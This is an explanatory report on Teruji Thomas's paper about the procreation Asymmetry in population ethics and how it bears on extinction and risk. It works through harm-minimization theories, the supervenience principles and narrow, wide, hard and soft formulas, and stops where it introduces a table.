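# Teruji Thomas on whether asymmetric views still favor reducing long-term risks

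## What is the Asymmetry, and why does it not settle what to do about extinction?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist, who they will be, and how well their lives will go. One of its best-known ideas is the Asymmetry, the view that we ought not to create people with bad lives, while creating people with good lives is permissible but not required. A bad life has a welfare level below zero, which means it contains more ill than good for the person who lives it, and a good life has a level above zero. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Teruji Thomas (2019) asks what someone who holds this view should think about human extinction and the far future, where an enormous number of possible lives is at stake and nobody can be certain what any action will do.

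Thomas wrote the paper at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in Oxford, which released it as a working paper in October 2019. A later version appeared in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. According to GPI's page for the paper, the working paper includes extra material on choices where pairwise verdicts form a cycle, and on "hard" versions of the Asymmetry (explained below). The cases and theories discussed here come from the working paper unless otherwise stated.

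### Two futures

Thomas begins by comparing the Good Future, which contains 10^20 flourishing human lives, with the Extinct Future, which contains no future lives. Totalism is the view that we ought to maximize expected (probability-weighted) total welfare, counting everyone who might exist. Suppose an action would replace a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future. One billionth of 10^20 is 10^11, so the action adds a hundred billion lives in expectation. About eight billion people are alive now. If future lives go roughly as well as present ones, the expected gain is more than ten times the welfare of everyone alive, so Totalism would justify destroying all of that present welfare for this tiny shift in probability.

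The Asymmetry offers a way to resist this. Thomas formulates it for choices where we can either add some people to the population or add nobody, and everyone else fares the same either way. If the new lives are certain to be bad, we ought not to create them, but if they are certain to be good, we may create them or not. So in a straight choice, we may let the Extinct Future come about. Extinction within our lifetimes would also kill eight billion people, and the Asymmetry does not weaken that objection, because it concerns only the people who would never come to exist.

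The usual argument for the view appeals to complaints. Thomas explained in a talk on the paper that if we create someone whose life is miserable, that person is in a sense our victim and has a complaint about what we did. If we decline to create someone who would have been happy, there is no victim to complain. Jonas Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, traces this explanation to Derek Parfit, who observed that it fits any moral theory whose basic aim is to avoid reasonable complaints.

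Thomas allows that there may be other reasons to care about humanity's survival, such as a value in its continuing that does not derive from anyone's welfare, but sets them aside. In this framing, Totalism and the Asymmetry differ on what impartial concern for people's welfare requires.

Even within that domain, the Asymmetry leaves most questions open. It covers only people who would *certainly* have good or bad lives, and choices that leave everyone else unaffected. Realistic efforts to prevent extinction meet neither condition, because they only lower the probability of extinction and they require sacrifices from people alive now. Elliott Thornley makes a similar point about incompleteness in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, adding that the Asymmetry gives no guidance when we could create more than one person. In 2019, Thomas knew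 of no worked-out view that combined the Asymmetry with a plausible treatment of uncertainty. Ralf Bader has since offered an account, in *The asymmetry*, meant to cover uncertainty about whether an act will add bad lives.

### The Harm Minimization View

The best-known attempt at a full theory is the Harm Minimization View, which Michael McDermott put forward in 1982. On this view, the harm to a person who exists under an option is the largest amount by which they could have been better off had we chosen differently. An option's total harm is the sum of these amounts over everyone who exists under it, and we ought to choose the option with the least total harm. Non-existence counts as a welfare level of zero.

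Thomas's simplest case shows how the Asymmetry follows from this rule. Adam exists at level 0 whatever we do, and we can create Eve at −1 or leave her uncreated. Creating her involves one unit of harm, since she could have had zero, and leaving her uncreated involves none, so we ought not to create her. Now suppose Eve's life would be at level 1. Creating her harms no one, and neither does leaving her uncreated, because only harms to people who exist under an option count against it. Either choice is therefore permissible.

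This is an elegant result, and it respects the complaint-based motive rather closely. The trouble starts with slightly more complicated cases.

The view as stated covers only cases where the outcome is certain, and the obvious extension is to minimize expected harm. In the case that Thomas calls Anti-Natalism, Eve's welfare will depend on a coin toss if we create her. She gets 100 if the coin lands on heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge. The theory forbids creating her, because doing so carries some expected harm and not creating her carries none. This holds however small the risk is. If the edge had a probability of one in a million, Eve's expected welfare would be just under 100 and the expected harm one millionth of a unit, but the theory would still forbid creating her because it counts no benefit that could outweigh the harm. Since any child might have a bad life, having children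 would be wrong unless it spared other people some greater harm.

We could instead measure harm by differences in a person's expected welfare, as Christopher Meacham's 2012 version of the view appears to do. But then we must decide how to treat the possibility that the person does not exist. If non-existence counts as zero, failing to create Eve at level 10 harms her by 10 units, so we are required to create her, which returns us to Totalism. Suppose we consider only how well off Eve would be *given* that she exists. Thomas compares a guaranteed life at −10 with a minute chance of a life at −11. This approach absurdly favors the guaranteed life, because it is better conditional on existence, even though it makes certain a misery that the other option would almost surely avoid.

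What seems right about Anti-Natalism is that we may create Eve, because her prospects are so good. Thomas captures this in the Expectational Asymmetry, a principle that uses expected welfare instead of certainty. On this principle, we ought not to create people if each has negative expected welfare. If each has positive expected welfare, we may create them but need not.

A parallel difficulty arises without any risk. In Mixed Addition, we can create either no one or three people, Eve and Cain at level 10 and Abel at −1. Only Abel would be harmed, so the Harm Minimization View forbids creating the three. On a larger scale, the view favors extinction, since any long future will include some people like Abel and the view gives no weight to the good lives around them. Meacham recognized the problem and suggested that considerations outside the theory might outweigh it. Thomas doubts that they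 would be strong enough, given that there could be trillions of bad lives to outweigh. The alternative is the Group-Level Asymmetry, which applies the two clauses to the *average* welfare of the additional people. If they would certainly have bad lives on average, we ought not to create them, and if they would certainly have good lives on average, we may create them but need not.

The idea is that good lives can offset bad ones. They can cancel the objection to creating Abel, but they cannot make creating the group a duty. Thomas draws on Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. Aaron likens a purely justifying reason to a lamppost, which can stop a tethered dog from running off without pulling it in the opposite direction. Jeff McMahan has objected that it would be ad hoc to say that good things merely justify creating people but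 give us positive reasons to help people who already exist. The complaint-based motive at least partly answers this objection, because an existing person who goes without a benefit is worse off than they could have been, while someone who never exists is not.

### Improvable lives

The remaining failure comes from a case by Jacob Ross, which involves three options. In Thomas's version the numbers are as follows.

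| | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | does not exist | 10 |
| Act 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Act 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

Act 2 is plainly the best choice. It is better for Adam than either alternative, and it gives Eve a good life. The Harm Minimization View itself favors Act 2 over each of the others when only two options are available. But when all three are available, the view requires Act 1. Adam's harm under Act 1 is only 10, since he could have had 20, while Eve's harm under Act 2 is 80, since she could have had 100. On this view, we must not create Eve because her good life could have been better, even though the only way to improve it would have been ruinous for Adam.

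Several recent theories are meant to keep the focus on harm while avoiding this result. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Tim Campbell (2026) calls them harm-avoidance theories, on which an option that harms no one is permissible, leaving aside choices between different possible people. Under McDermott's own 2019 revision, a person can reasonably object to an option only if some alternative is both better for that person and contains less total harm. Eve would prefer Act 3 to Act 2, but Act 3 contains far more harm, so her objection is unreasonable and Act 2 becomes permissible. But Adam's objection to Act 1 is also unreasonable, because the alternative he would prefer contains 80 units of harm, compared with 10 in Act 1. The revised theory therefore permits both acts, whereas Thomas thinks that one ought to choose Act 2.

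Joe Horton's 2021 theory does give that verdict. Roughly, an objection counts only if the alternative the objector appeals to produces more total welfare and nobody could reasonably object to that alternative. Eve's appeal to Act 3 fails because Act 3 would give her and Adam a total of −100, while Act 2 gives them 40. Adam's appeal to Act 2 succeeds, which rules out Act 1. Thornley shows that the problem then arises in another case. Suppose we can create Amy alone at welfare 1, Amy and Bobby both at 49, or Bobby alone at 100. Horton's theory permits the first option but forbids the second, because Bobby could have had 100. Yet the second is far better for Amy and gives Bobby a life as good as hers.

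Another approach is to compare options two at a time and count only the harm within each pair. In *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, Tim Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024) find this "tournament" structure in both the published version of Thomas's paper and a theory by Abelard Podgorski. On this approach, Eve's 80 units of harm count against Act 2 only when it is compared with Act 3, and Act 2 still wins that comparison. Act 2 also beats Act 1, so both theories require it.

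These theories have problems of their own. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe three options: (A) only George exists, with welfare 100; (B) George has 101 and Jane has 0; and (C) George has −100 and Jane has 202. If only A and C are available, Thomas's published theory permits either. If B is also available, the theory requires C, which is dreadful for George. This is because B beats A by George's one extra unit, C beats B because Jane gains 202 while George loses 201, and nothing beats C. Podgorski's theory avoids this result, but Thornley finds that it can make an act permissible merely because we could have done something slightly worse for one of the people involved.

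Campbell also proves that no harm-avoidance theory can avoid every implausible result. Suppose Ella will exist whatever we do. We can leave her alone at −9, raise her to 1 while creating a vast number of people at 1, or put her at −10 while creating those same people at 1,000. The first option seems wrong when everyone could have had a good life. The second leaves each of the new people 999 units worse off than they could have been. The third is worse for Ella than the first, and in a choice between only those two, a harm-avoidance theory must permit the first, which harms no one. So the theory must accept one of four things: leaving only a bad life in existence, allowing unlimited harm, requiring a greater harm to Ella to spare her a smaller one, or implying that every option is wrong. Campbell regards this as evidence against the Asymmetry itself. The problem is serious, but it arises only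 when there are at least three options, and the disputes that most divide supporters of the Asymmetry need only two.

### Narrow and wide views

One of these disputes concerns the non-identity problem. Many of our choices affect who will exist as well as how well off people will be. In Thomas's Basic Non-Identity case, we can create Eve at level 1 or a different person, Eve′, at level 10. If we could instead create Eve herself at level 10, creating her at level 1 would harm her and so be wrong on the Harm Minimization View. But in this case Eve could not have been better off, and Eve′ is not harmed by never existing, so either choice is permissible. Thomas calls views with this implication narrow. Wide views require us to create the better-off person, even though that is someone else.

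Many people find the wide verdict compelling. Aaron recalls Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who could have a child now and give it a poor start in life, or wait and give a different child a better start. Climate policy poses the same kind of choice on a much larger scale, since it affects both who will be born and the conditions they will live in. If most of what we do eventually changes the identities of future people, as Parfit argued, then on a narrow view we lose much of our reason to improve their lives. But Thomas points out that replacing bad lives with good ones remains important on nearly any view, because people with bad lives have a complaint.

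One argument for the narrow verdict is that, if there is no reason to create a person with a good life, it is awkward to explain why there should be *more* reason to create one such person than another. David Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that we do better to accept the counterintuitive conclusion than to reject any of the premises that lead to it. Thomas adapts one of Boonin's counterexamples to the wide verdict. Suppose that Eve at level 1 is a horse, with the fairly low welfare typical of even a good horse's life, and that Eve′ is human. Creating the horse instead of the human hardly seems objectionable, but it should be objectionable if a difference in welfare is enough to generate a requirement.

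The example counts against an unrestricted wide view, but a more discriminating one can avoid the objection. On Aaron's theory, we have reason to prevent the misfortune of unfulfilled potential, measured by what members of one's kind can attain. A human who dies at thirty suffers more of this misfortune than one who dies at seventy. A flourishing cat suffers very little of it, so there is nothing wrong with creating the cat instead of a human. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Theron Pummer proposes another view, on which the suffering within a life gives us a requiring reason against creating it, while the happiness merely permits us to create it. Thomas develops theories of both kinds without taking a side.

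### Hard and soft views

Basic Non-Identity holds the number of people fixed. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit says the harder questions arise when the number varies, and extinction is the extreme case. In Thomas's Costly Addition, Adam can exist alone at welfare level 10, or at 9 alongside Eve and Cain, who also have 9. Adding them raises total welfare from 10 to 27, but Adam loses one unit. Hard views forbid creating good lives whenever this lowers the average welfare of people who exist anyway, so they forbid the addition. Soft views can permit it, and a typical soft view does so as long as total welfare does not fall. If Adam stands for the present generation, a hard view implies that we may not secure humanity's future if doing so would leave us even slightly worse off on balance.

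Many theorists find the hard verdict attractive, extreme as it sounds. Melinda Roberts imagines a choice between feeding a starving child and creating an additional happy one, and surely we ought to feed the starving child. Another motivation is the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast population with lives barely worth living replaces a smaller one whose lives are excellent. If the smaller group would exist in either case, a soft view can permit the change, given enough additional people. Thomas does not find these intuitions decisive, partly because our response to the starving child may reflect the agent's power over the child more than the balance of welfare. Soft views also only ever *permit* the sacrifice, so they avoid an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* raises against Totalism, which is that it would sometimes oblige us to create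 happy people even when this leaves others much worse off.

The soft verdict fits ordinary practice since, as Campbell and Kaczmarek observe, it seems permissible for parents to give up some of their own welfare to have a happy child. It also fits better with the treatment of Mixed Addition. If the good lives of Eve and Cain can justify creating Abel at −1, Thomas finds it puzzling that they could not also justify a loss of one unit to Adam. Defenders of a hard view can reply that people who exist anyway have a special claim on us, but they must then explain why good new lives can offset the misery of a newly created person but not small losses to people who exist anyway.

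Suppose we can choose between two options. Under the first, Eve will exist at level 10 if a coin lands heads and won't exist if it lands tails. Under the second, she will exist at level 9 either way. Roberts herself thinks that either option is permissible, and Thomas agrees. Yet the choice closely resembles Costly Addition, because the second option gives Eve one unit less if the coin lands heads and a good life if it lands tails. Someone who forbids the loss to Adam but permits the loss to Eve must explain why risk makes the difference.

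## How can a view about certain outcomes be extended to risky ones?

Neither expected harm nor expected welfare gave a satisfactory way to extend the Harm Minimization View to risky choices. Thomas therefore proposes three supervenience principles rather than another formula for risk. Each gives a condition under which two choices must be decided alike: if the first option is permissible in one choice, the first option is permissible in the other, and likewise for the second. Together, the principles imply that a view about certain outcomes fully determines what to say about risky ones.

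### Three principles

Suppose we must choose between two options before a fair coin lands. Each cell in the tables below gives a person's welfare under the first option and then under the second. "None" means that the person does not exist.

Under Personwise Supervenience, we find, for each person and each pair of welfare levels, the probability that the person would get one level under the first option and the other under the second. If these probabilities are all the same in two choices, we must decide both choices in the same way.

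| | Choice 1, heads | Choice 1, tails | Choice 2, heads | Choice 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 6 | 8 / 3 |
| Eve | 5 / 7 | 4 / none | 5 / 7 | 4 / none |

In both choices, Adam has a 50% chance of facing "8 or 3" and a 50% chance of facing "2 or 6". The choices differ only in which pair he faces on heads and which on tails, and Eve's row is the same in both. The principle applies only if we swap Adam's levels under both options. Swapping them under the first option alone would leave him facing "2 or 3" on heads and "8 or 6" on tails. This restriction matters to anyone drawn to the Asymmetry, because whether an option harms someone depends on what that person would otherwise have had.

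Under Statewise Supervenience, we go down the columns instead of along the rows. For each state of the world (here, heads or tails), we count how many people face each pair of levels. If these counts are the same in two choices, the verdicts must be the same too.

| | Choice 1, heads | Choice 1, tails | Choice 3, heads | Choice 3, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 8 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 2 / 6 |
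| Eve | 5 / 7 | 4 / none | 8 / 3 | 4 / none |

In both choices, if the coin lands heads, one person faces "8 or 3" and the other faces "5 or 7", though Adam and Eve have swapped places. The principle is a kind of impartiality, since it doesn't matter which person is affected in which way.

Under Scale Invariance, the verdict should stay the same if we add a clone of Adam, whose welfare matches his in every state under every option. It should also stay the same if we add a million clones, or multiply a more varied population by a million.

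| | Small choice, heads | Small choice, tails | Scaled up, heads | Scaled up, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 10 / 5 | 0 / none | 10 / 5 | 0 / none |
| Eve | not involved | not involved | 10 / 5 | 0 / none |

### From three people to one gamble

Thomas's main technical result is the Supervenience Theorem. It shows that if a theory satisfies all three principles, its verdicts in cases without uncertainty determine its verdicts in every other case, and so do its verdicts in cases where only one person might exist. The theorem generalizes earlier results that Thomas proved with David McCarthy and Kalle Mikkola.

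Mixed Addition shows how the principles work together. In this case, we can create either nobody or three people: Eve and Cain at level 10 and Abel at −1. Suppose there are three equally likely states that don't affect anyone's welfare, such as three possible results of a lottery on another continent. The table lists each person's welfare in the three states if we create them.

| | Original outcome | After Statewise Supervenience | After Personwise Supervenience |
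|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, −1 | 10, 10, −1 |
| Cain | 10, 10, 10 | 10, −1, 10 | 10, 10, −1 |
| Abel | −1, −1, −1 | −1, 10, 10 | 10, 10, −1 |

We can introduce the three states by Personwise Supervenience, because everyone's probabilities stay the same. We can then give the bad life to a different person in each state by Statewise Supervenience, since every state still contains two people at 10 and one at −1. Each person now has a two-thirds chance of 10 and a one-third chance of −1. We can use Personwise Supervenience again to rearrange the states so that all three people get the bad life in the same state. They are then clones, and we can reduce them to one person by Scale Invariance.

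The choice is now whether to create a single person with a two-thirds chance of welfare 10 and a one-third chance of −1. That person's expected welfare is 19/3, which is also the average welfare of the original three. So anyone who accepts the principles and would permit this gamble must also permit creating the trio, even though Abel is certain to have a bad life. The general argument makes the Expectational Asymmetry and the Group-Level Asymmetry equivalent.

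The argument also works in reverse. A view that forbids creating the trio, such as the Harm Minimization View, must also forbid the gamble. Thomas points out that minimizing expected total harm is the only way to extend that view to risky choices while respecting the three principles. The view's opposition to having children and its opposition to any future containing some bad lives therefore have the same source, and no other treatment of risk would remove one without the other.

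A critic who accepts the gamble but not the trio must reject some step, most naturally the rotation. Only that step changes anyone's prospects, taking Abel from certain misery to a two-thirds chance of a good life. The critic can say that Eve's happiness does not compensate Abel, whereas a person who takes a gamble at least might win it. This worry is serious, and it is why the argument depends so heavily on Statewise Supervenience.

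Costly Addition reduces to a one-person case in the same way. On a hard view, we must then give someone a one-third chance of existing at welfare level 10 instead of ensuring that they exist at level 9.

### The general proof and its limits

To reduce an arbitrary choice to a choice about one person, Thomas imagines someone who has an equal chance of occupying each possible person's place. If there are *n* possible people and a state has probability *p*, this person has a *p*/*n* chance of facing what any given person would face in that state. As in the example, the proof adds irrelevant states, one for each way of permuting the population, then uses the three principles to rearrange people within states, align their fortunes and merge the resulting clones.

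We can instead remove the uncertainty by replacing probabilities with people. Suppose heads has a probability of one-third and tails two-thirds. For each person in the original choice, we introduce one new person who is sure to have the welfare levels the original person has under heads, and two who are sure to have the levels from tails. (The formula in the working paper's appendix gives every state the same number of copies, which is right only if the states are equally likely. Making the number of copies proportional to the probabilities fixes this.) The result depends on the *expected number* of people who face each combination of welfare levels, as a share of all possible people.

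The theorem requires probabilities to be rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers) because, in this construction, no whole number of people could represent a probability of 1/√2. This restriction affects only the reduction to certain outcomes, and Thomas doubts that it matters much, since two plausible theories that agreed about all rational probabilities would hardly disagree about the rest. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and finitely many people. Limiting the number of people avoids the separate paradoxes of infinite ethics.

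A more important limit for the long-term future is that Thomas represents uncertainty by a single probability distribution. We often cannot say whether the chance of a distant catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million. Thomas sets such imprecise probabilities aside but mentions one way to handle them, which is to permit an option if it would be permissible on at least one probability assignment we consider reasonable.

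### Totals, averages and the chance of not existing

None of this presupposes the Asymmetry. If we maximize total welfare when outcomes are certain, the principles lead to maximizing expected total welfare under risk. If we give extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, they lead to maximizing the expected sum of weighted welfare, a view known as ex post prioritarianism.

A theory that maximizes average welfare under certainty and obeys the three principles must rank risky prospects by their expected total welfare divided by their expected number of people. This can differ from the expected average. Consider an even chance of one person at level 10 or three people at level 2. The expected total is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 and the expected number of people is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, so the prospect scores 4, although its expected average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6. As Thomas remarked in the talk, the ratio of expected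 total to expected number "isn't the expected anything", and ranking options by it can violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

The ratio of expected total welfare to expected population still has some appeal. Thomas's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), compares two lotteries. In the first, heads creates 99 people at 10 and tails creates only Ann, at −20. In the second, heads creates the same 99 people at −20 and tails creates only Ann, at 10. The expected average is −5 in both lotteries, although the second is very bad for everyone but Ann. The ratio is 9.7 for the first lottery and −19.7 for the second. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) go further in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, showing that ranking options by expected average welfare can go against the interests of every affected person.

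The thesis also uses forerunners of the supervenience principles to rank lotteries from better to worse. Together, these forerunners imply a version of the veil of ignorance, on which we evaluate a population as if one individual had an equal chance of living each life in it. This left what Thomas called the "risky existential question" of how good or bad it is for a person to have some chance of never existing.

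Suppose we can incubate a frozen embryo, which will become Jill with a life at level 6, or toss a coin and create her at level 10 only if it lands heads. If non-existence counts as zero, the coin toss has an expected value of only 5 for Jill, and this approach leads back to Totalism. If we consider only how well off Jill would be given that she exists, the coin toss is better for her, but this approach leads to the averaging view. If existence and non-existence cannot be compared at all, we cannot compare any two lotteries that differ in their expected number of people, so we could say almost nothing about extinction.

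None of these answers is easy to reconcile with neutrality about creating happy people, and the thesis suggested that such neutrality might require a larger departure from ranking outcomes by their value. The later principles make that departure by linking whole choices, with each person's levels kept in pairs, and by addressing what is permissible. A theory can therefore permit either option for Jill without treating the two as equally good.

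### Fairness, equality and population size

Two classic objections in the ethics of distribution bear on the first two principles. Suppose we can either give Ann and Bob 5 units of welfare each or choose one of the arrangements below. Each cell lists a person's welfare if a coin lands heads, then if it lands tails.

| | Fixed | Tossed | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, 10 | 10, 2 | 10, 2 |
| Bob | 2, 2 | 2, 10 | 10, 2 |

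Statewise Supervenience implies that we may choose Tossed over the equal division if and only if we may choose Fixed over it. The economist Peter Diamond would have objected that tossing a coin is fairer than simply favoring Ann. Personwise Supervenience implies the same of Tossed and Shared, because each person has the same prospects in both. But Roger Myerson pointed out that an egalitarian can prefer Shared because it guarantees that Ann and Bob end up equally well off.

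Thomas replies to both objections by slightly reducing everyone's welfare in the option that is supposed to be better. If Tossed is better than Fixed because it is fairer, it should remain at least as good after this reduction. But it is then certain to produce a worse distribution of welfare than Fixed, ignoring who gets which share. Similarly, if Shared is better than Tossed because it is more equal, it should remain better after a slight reduction, even though Ann and Bob then both have worse prospects than under Tossed. A committed egalitarian may accept these results, but they show that the value of fairness and equality in these cases does not consist in anyone's welfare being higher. Thomas can therefore set fairness and equality aside in the working paper, as considerations to weigh alongside impartial concern for people's welfare.

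Scale Invariance conflicts with "variable-value" views, which behave like Totalism for small populations and like averaging for large ones. On one version, described by Yew-Kwang Ng, a population of *n* people with average welfare *w* has a value of (1 − 0.9^*n*) × *w*. One person at welfare level 10 then has a value of 1 and two people at level 9 have a value of 1.71, so the pair is better. But if we multiply both populations by a thousand, their values are almost exactly 10 and 9, and the ranking flips. Thomas does little to refute such views beyond alluding to the standard criticisms, and claims only that Scale Invariance is plausible for reasons of beneficence. This gives readers who think extra lives matter less as the population grows little reason to accept it.

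### Different people in different states

The doubt most relevant to the Asymmetry concerns Statewise Supervenience. Suppose one option creates Eve at level 1 if the coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails, while the other creates nobody on heads and Eve at level 10 on tails. It seems that we ought to choose the second option for Eve's sake. Now suppose instead that the first option would create Ann at level 1 on heads, and the second would create a different person, Bea, at level 10 on tails. The second option is no longer better for any one person, but Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict in both cases.

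Thomas defends this result with an argument about names, which draws on the work of the philosopher Anna Mahtani. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Mahtani (2017) argued that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. Her later paper *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives the example of a doctor with two patients, Alice and Belinda, and one dose of medicine. A full dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived first and a Ms Jones will come later, but has no idea which of them is Alice. Giving the full dose to whoever came first means an expected welfare of 5 each for Alice and Belinda, so it seems better for both than splitting the dose. But if we call the same two patients Ms Smith and Ms Jones, the same policy gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, so it is worse for Ms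 Jones than splitting.

We can do something similar with Eve. Let Eve′ be another possible person, who would not exist in any outcome of Eve's case. We use "Ann" to name whoever is Eve on heads and Eve′ on tails, and "Bea" to name whoever is Eve′ on heads and Eve on tails. Under these names, the first option creates Ann at level 1 on heads, and the second creates Bea at level 10 on tails. This is the case that was supposed to differ from Eve's. If the verdict should not depend on our choice of names, it should be the same in both cases.

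Thomas admits that this way of transforming cases looks suspicious. One could object that "Eve" is a proper name while the new "Ann" is a contrivance, but it is hard to turn that distinction into a rule. Mahtani points out in a later paper that we can coin a proper name for anyone we can describe, and that a decision-maker might come to know a great deal about the person behind a contrived description. We also cannot require names to pick out the same person in every state, because someone who does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair has to allow for states in which the two names belong to different people. The argument seems to me strongest for distant generations, whose members nobody can yet name or describe in any detail, and harder to accept for a particular frozen embryo.

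There is also a reason to distrust the original intuition about Eve. If we knew the coin would land heads, we would be choosing between Eve at level 1 and nobody, and the Asymmetry would permit either. If we knew it would land tails, we would be choosing between nobody and Eve at level 10, and again either would be permissible. It would be odd if we acquired a duty merely by not knowing how the coin will land. Still, choosing the first option does seem gratuitous, and Thomas finds the case unclear. The three principles do not settle it on their own, but they imply that it must be treated the same way as Basic Non-Identity, the choice between creating Eve at level 1 and creating Eve′ at level 10. A wide view must require the second option in both cases, while a narrow view must permit either.

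## Which theories of the Asymmetry does Thomas build?

If the three supervenience principles hold, a theory of the Asymmetry only has to cover cases where we know how every option will turn out. Thomas starts with a formula for comparing two options, then adds a method for choosing among three or more.

The formula gives a number, R(x/y), for the strength of the reasons to choose x over y when x and y are the only options. We ought to choose x if the number is positive and y if it is negative, and we may choose either if it is zero. Thomas gives four versions, one for each combination of narrow or wide with hard or soft. All four agree with Totalism when the same people will exist whatever we do, so they differ only over people whose existence depends on the choice.

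### Offsetting

Simply adding up welfare would require us to create good lives, but if we ignored good lives, a single bad life could rule out a whole future. Thomas therefore lets good lives cancel out other considerations but not outweigh them.

For two numbers r and s, "r offset by s" works as follows:

- If r and s are both positive or both negative, the result is r.
- If r is positive and s is negative, the result is r + s, or zero if r + s is negative.
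- If r is negative and s is positive, the result is r + s, or zero if r + s is positive.

For example, −30 offset by 20 is −10, and −1 offset by 20 is 0 rather than 19. Offsetting can move the first number closer to 0, but never past 0 or further from it.

The idea comes from work on reasons in general. Gert (2003), in *Requiring and justifying*, argues against the common assumption that each reason has a single strength. On that assumption, if we may reasonably do either of two things, the reasons for them must be roughly equal. Gert shows that this leads to intransitive or counterintuitive claims about which reasons are equally strong. Creating people illustrates the problem. We may create nobody or create Eve at level 10, and we may create nobody or create Eve at level 20, but creating her at 20 is not on a par with creating her at 10. Gert instead gives each reason two separate strengths,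 one for justifying an action and one for requiring it, so a reason can be strong in the first way and have little or no strength in the second.

McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, similarly distinguishes "reason-giving weight" from "canceling weight". Most people think that the good things in a child's life can cancel the suffering that any life contains, even if they give us no reason to have the child. To show that these good things must have canceling weight, McMahan imagines that we can provide birth control to only one of two couples. One couple would have a child who lives for two years in almost unbroken pain. The other would have a child with a long and happy life that contains slightly more suffering in total, because it lasts more than eighty years. If happiness cancels nothing, we should give the birth control to the second couple, because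 their child would suffer more in total.

This example concerns suffering and happiness within one life. Thomas extends the idea to suffering and happiness in different lives, and presumes that McMahan would allow this, although Eve's happiness does not compensate Abel.

### The narrow views

Thomas sorts the people in a choice into necessary people, who exist under both options, and contingent people, who exist under only one. The narrow views use three quantities, each of which is a total under x minus the corresponding total under y:

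- N is the difference in the total welfare of necessary people.
- B is the difference in the total welfare of contingent people with bad lives.
- G is the difference in the total welfare of contingent people with good lives.

On the narrow soft view,

R(x/y) = (N + B) offset by G.

This view differs from the Harm Minimization View only in letting good lives offset harms, since N + B is the difference in total harm between the two options. In Mixed Addition, creating Eve and Cain at 10 and Abel at −1 gives N = 0, B = −1 and G = 20. The 20 fully offsets the −1, so the result is 0 and we may either create the three or not. In Costly Addition, Adam's loss gives N = −1 and the two new lives at 9 give G = 18, so the result is again 0.

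On the narrow hard view,

R(x/y) = N + (B offset by G).

Good lives can now cancel only the badness of other contingent lives. Losses to necessary people are outside the brackets, so nothing can offset them. Mixed Addition still scores 0, but Costly Addition scores −1, so the theory forbids the addition.

Good lives could offset bad ones in different ways. Suppose that x creates Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, while y creates only Abel, at 5. Eve and Abel balance out, so G is 0 and nothing is left to offset Cain's bad life. Both narrow views therefore require y. If the good lives under each option instead offset the bad lives under that same option, Eve's life would cancel Cain's, and either option would be permissible. Thomas finds the first verdict more plausible but knows of no discussion of the question in the literature. We could also let good lives offset bad ones by only part of their welfare,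 such as half. This would forbid more options, but it would violate the Group-Level Asymmetry, since a group with good lives on average might no longer offset its own bad lives.

Thomas regards the narrow soft view as theoretically the most natural of the four, and calls it a permissive cousin of expected Totalism because it always permits the option with the most total welfare. The difference in total welfare between x and y is N + B + G. Suppose x has at least as much as y. If N + B is zero or positive, offsetting cannot make it negative. If N + B is negative, G must be large enough to cancel it, so offsetting brings it to zero. Either way, we are not required to choose y over x. The soft view often leaves us free to choose something else when Totalism would require x.

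### Excess people and the wide views

A wide view also has to count the difference between creating Eve and creating a better-off Eve′. Meacham matches people in one outcome with "counterparts" in the other and treats each pair as one person. Thomas objects that Meacham's way of choosing counterparts is inconsistent over time. Thomas instead proposes matching as many people as possible and treating every way of matching the contingent people as equally likely to be correct.

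Let x be the option with at least as many people. Suppose that x has *m* contingent people with average welfare *a*, and y has *n* contingent people with average welfare *b*. We can match *n* people on each side, which leaves *m* − *n* excess people in x. No particular individuals are the excess ones. They are a statistical share of the group, and Thomas gives them the group's average welfare. The wide views then add two quantities to N:

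- S = *n*(*a* − *b*), the difference in welfare between the matched contingent people.
- E = (*m* − *n*)*a*, the total welfare of the excess people.

(If y has no contingent people, S is zero.) On the wide hard view,

R(x/y) = N + S if E is zero or positive, and N + S + E if E is negative.

The matched people count as much as necessary people, but the excess people count only if their lives are bad on average. This view needs no separate offsetting step, because averaging already combines good and bad lives. In the talk on the paper, Thomas described this combination as probably the most popular type of view.

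On the wide soft view,

R(x/y) = (N + S) offset by E if E is zero or positive, and N + S + E if E is negative.

The only change is that good excess lives can now cancel reasons against x. Suppose x creates five people averaging 4 and y creates two different people averaging 6. Then S = 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 and E = 3 × 4 = 12. The wide hard view requires y with strength 4. The wide soft view permits either option, because 12 more than cancels −4. Both narrow views also permit either, assuming nobody has a bad life. Totalism requires x, because its total is 20 and y's is 12.

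The wide soft view always permits the option with the most total welfare, for much the same reason as the narrow soft view does. The difference in total welfare is N + S + E, and a positive E can cancel a deficit in N + S if the larger population has at least as much total welfare as the smaller one. If the smaller population has more total welfare, E is too small to cancel the deficit.

The table shows R for the first option named in each of three cases from earlier in the report.

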